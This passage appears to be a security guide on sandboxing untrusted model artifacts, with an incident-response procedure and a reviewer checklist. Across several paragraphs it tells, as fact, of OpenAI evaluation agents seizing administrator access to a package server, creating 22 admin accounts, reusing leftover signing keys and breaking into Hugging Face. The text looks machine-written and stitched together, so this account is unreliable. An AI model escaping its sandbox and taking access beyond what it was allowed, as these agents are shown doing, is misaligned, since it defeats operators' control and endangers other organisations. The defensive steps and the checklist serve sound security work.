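Both companies had warnings before the damage was complete. Hugging Face's systems blocked many attempts to make its servers request internal addresses, and Kaspersky reports that nobody reacted to these blocks for several days. Security software often logs blocked attempts as routine. But no job in a sealed sandbox should try to connect at all, so even one blocked attempt is worth investigating.

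Hugging Face probably responded late because its software rated the threat too low to page anyone over a weekend. ZenML, Hatagale and Kaspersky report that the software connected the separate signals of the attack but didn't get people's attention. Noze writes that nothing connected the signals, which is less likely because Hugging Face credits the connected signals with revealing the attack. Hugging Face now pages a responder within minutes of a severe alert on any day of the week.

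On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring software alerted staff to a scan of the research network. Responders traced the scan to an evaluation whose agents were using the package server as a message board and a route to other machines. Agents had held administrator access to the server since the previous evening. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop, and the agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later.

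OpenAI has since given teams that receive a severe alert 30 minutes to show that it is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. An intake team can be stricter and let the launcher stop the job automatically, since a false alarm in the example means repeating only about 35 minutes of work.

Kaspersky recommends drills that measure how quickly people respond at night and on weekends. The team could run the outside-address probe unannounced on a Saturday night and time the response. Hatagale suggests replaying the recorded Hugging Face intrusion against a company's own monitoring and noting which action first triggers an alarm and whether ordinary conversion jobs trigger it too. The replay would suit a large platform better than a small team, which can learn most of what it needs from the probes.

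### Responding to an alarm

A blocked action in a sealed sandbox usually means the artifact is hostile and the isolation worked. If someone uses the canary or a connection succeeds, the isolation has failed and other systems may be at risk. The same five steps apply in both cases, but an isolation failure requires a much wider search.

1. **Stop.** Pause the container instead of deleting it, because pausing halts the code but keeps its memory for investigators. Cut the machine's network connection and block other jobs from opening the same digests.
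2. **Preserve.** Save the artifact, the output folder, the logs, the monitor's record and a copy of the disk. Treat all of it as hostile. Hugging Face found that hosted AI models refused to analyse the attack data, so it used an open model on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in-house. It advises choosing and testing such a model before an incident.
3. **Revoke.** Replace every credential that the job or its machine could have reached, not only those that appear in the logs. A sealed job should have had only the canary. Signing keys are especially urgent. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents regained administrator access with signing-key material that earlier agents had left in the package server's cache.
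4. **Rebuild.** Delete the machine and start a new one from an approved image after fixing the cause. Cleaning up by hand is unreliable because an intruder can leave many footholds. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, and still rebuilt the whole cluster. The new machine has to pass the acceptance test before it opens anything.
5. **Trace released outputs.** Use the signed release records to find every file made from the artifact, including any models trained on it. If the isolation failed, also check everything that the same machine or image has produced since its last passed test. Withdraw those files, tell anyone who received them and report the artifact to the hub.

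### A reviewer's checklist

Someone who didn't build the sandbox should be able to complete this checklist from records alone. If an answer is no or the evidence is missing, the job should wait.

| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Did the team fetch an exact version? | Full commit hash and a digest for every file |
| Did the fetch stage refuse code, package lists and assistant settings that nobody approved? | List of files in the intake store |
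| Are the loaders and decoders up to date? | Image digest, lockfile and build date |
| Are remote code, unrestricted pickle loading and template evaluation off? | Job script and environment settings |
| Is the barrier strong enough for this type of file? | Type of sandbox, and what else the machine holds |
| Is the network closed? | Network probe results, with controls that succeeded |
| Is the job free of real credentials? | Names of variables, list of mounts and the machine's cloud role |
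| Do the limits on memory, processes, disk space and time work? | Results of a test for each limit |
| Has the sandbox passed its test since the last change? | Dates of the test and of the latest image, kernel, cluster and policy changes |
| Would an alarm reach a person on a weekend? | Date and response time of the last drill |
| Does this job have its own working canary? | Record linking the canary to the job, and a test alarm |
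| Did any coding assistant work under the same limits? | Its sandbox settings and a list of the changes it made |
| Did a separate container check the output? | Signed release record |
| Can the team find everything made from this artifact? | Result of a trial search |
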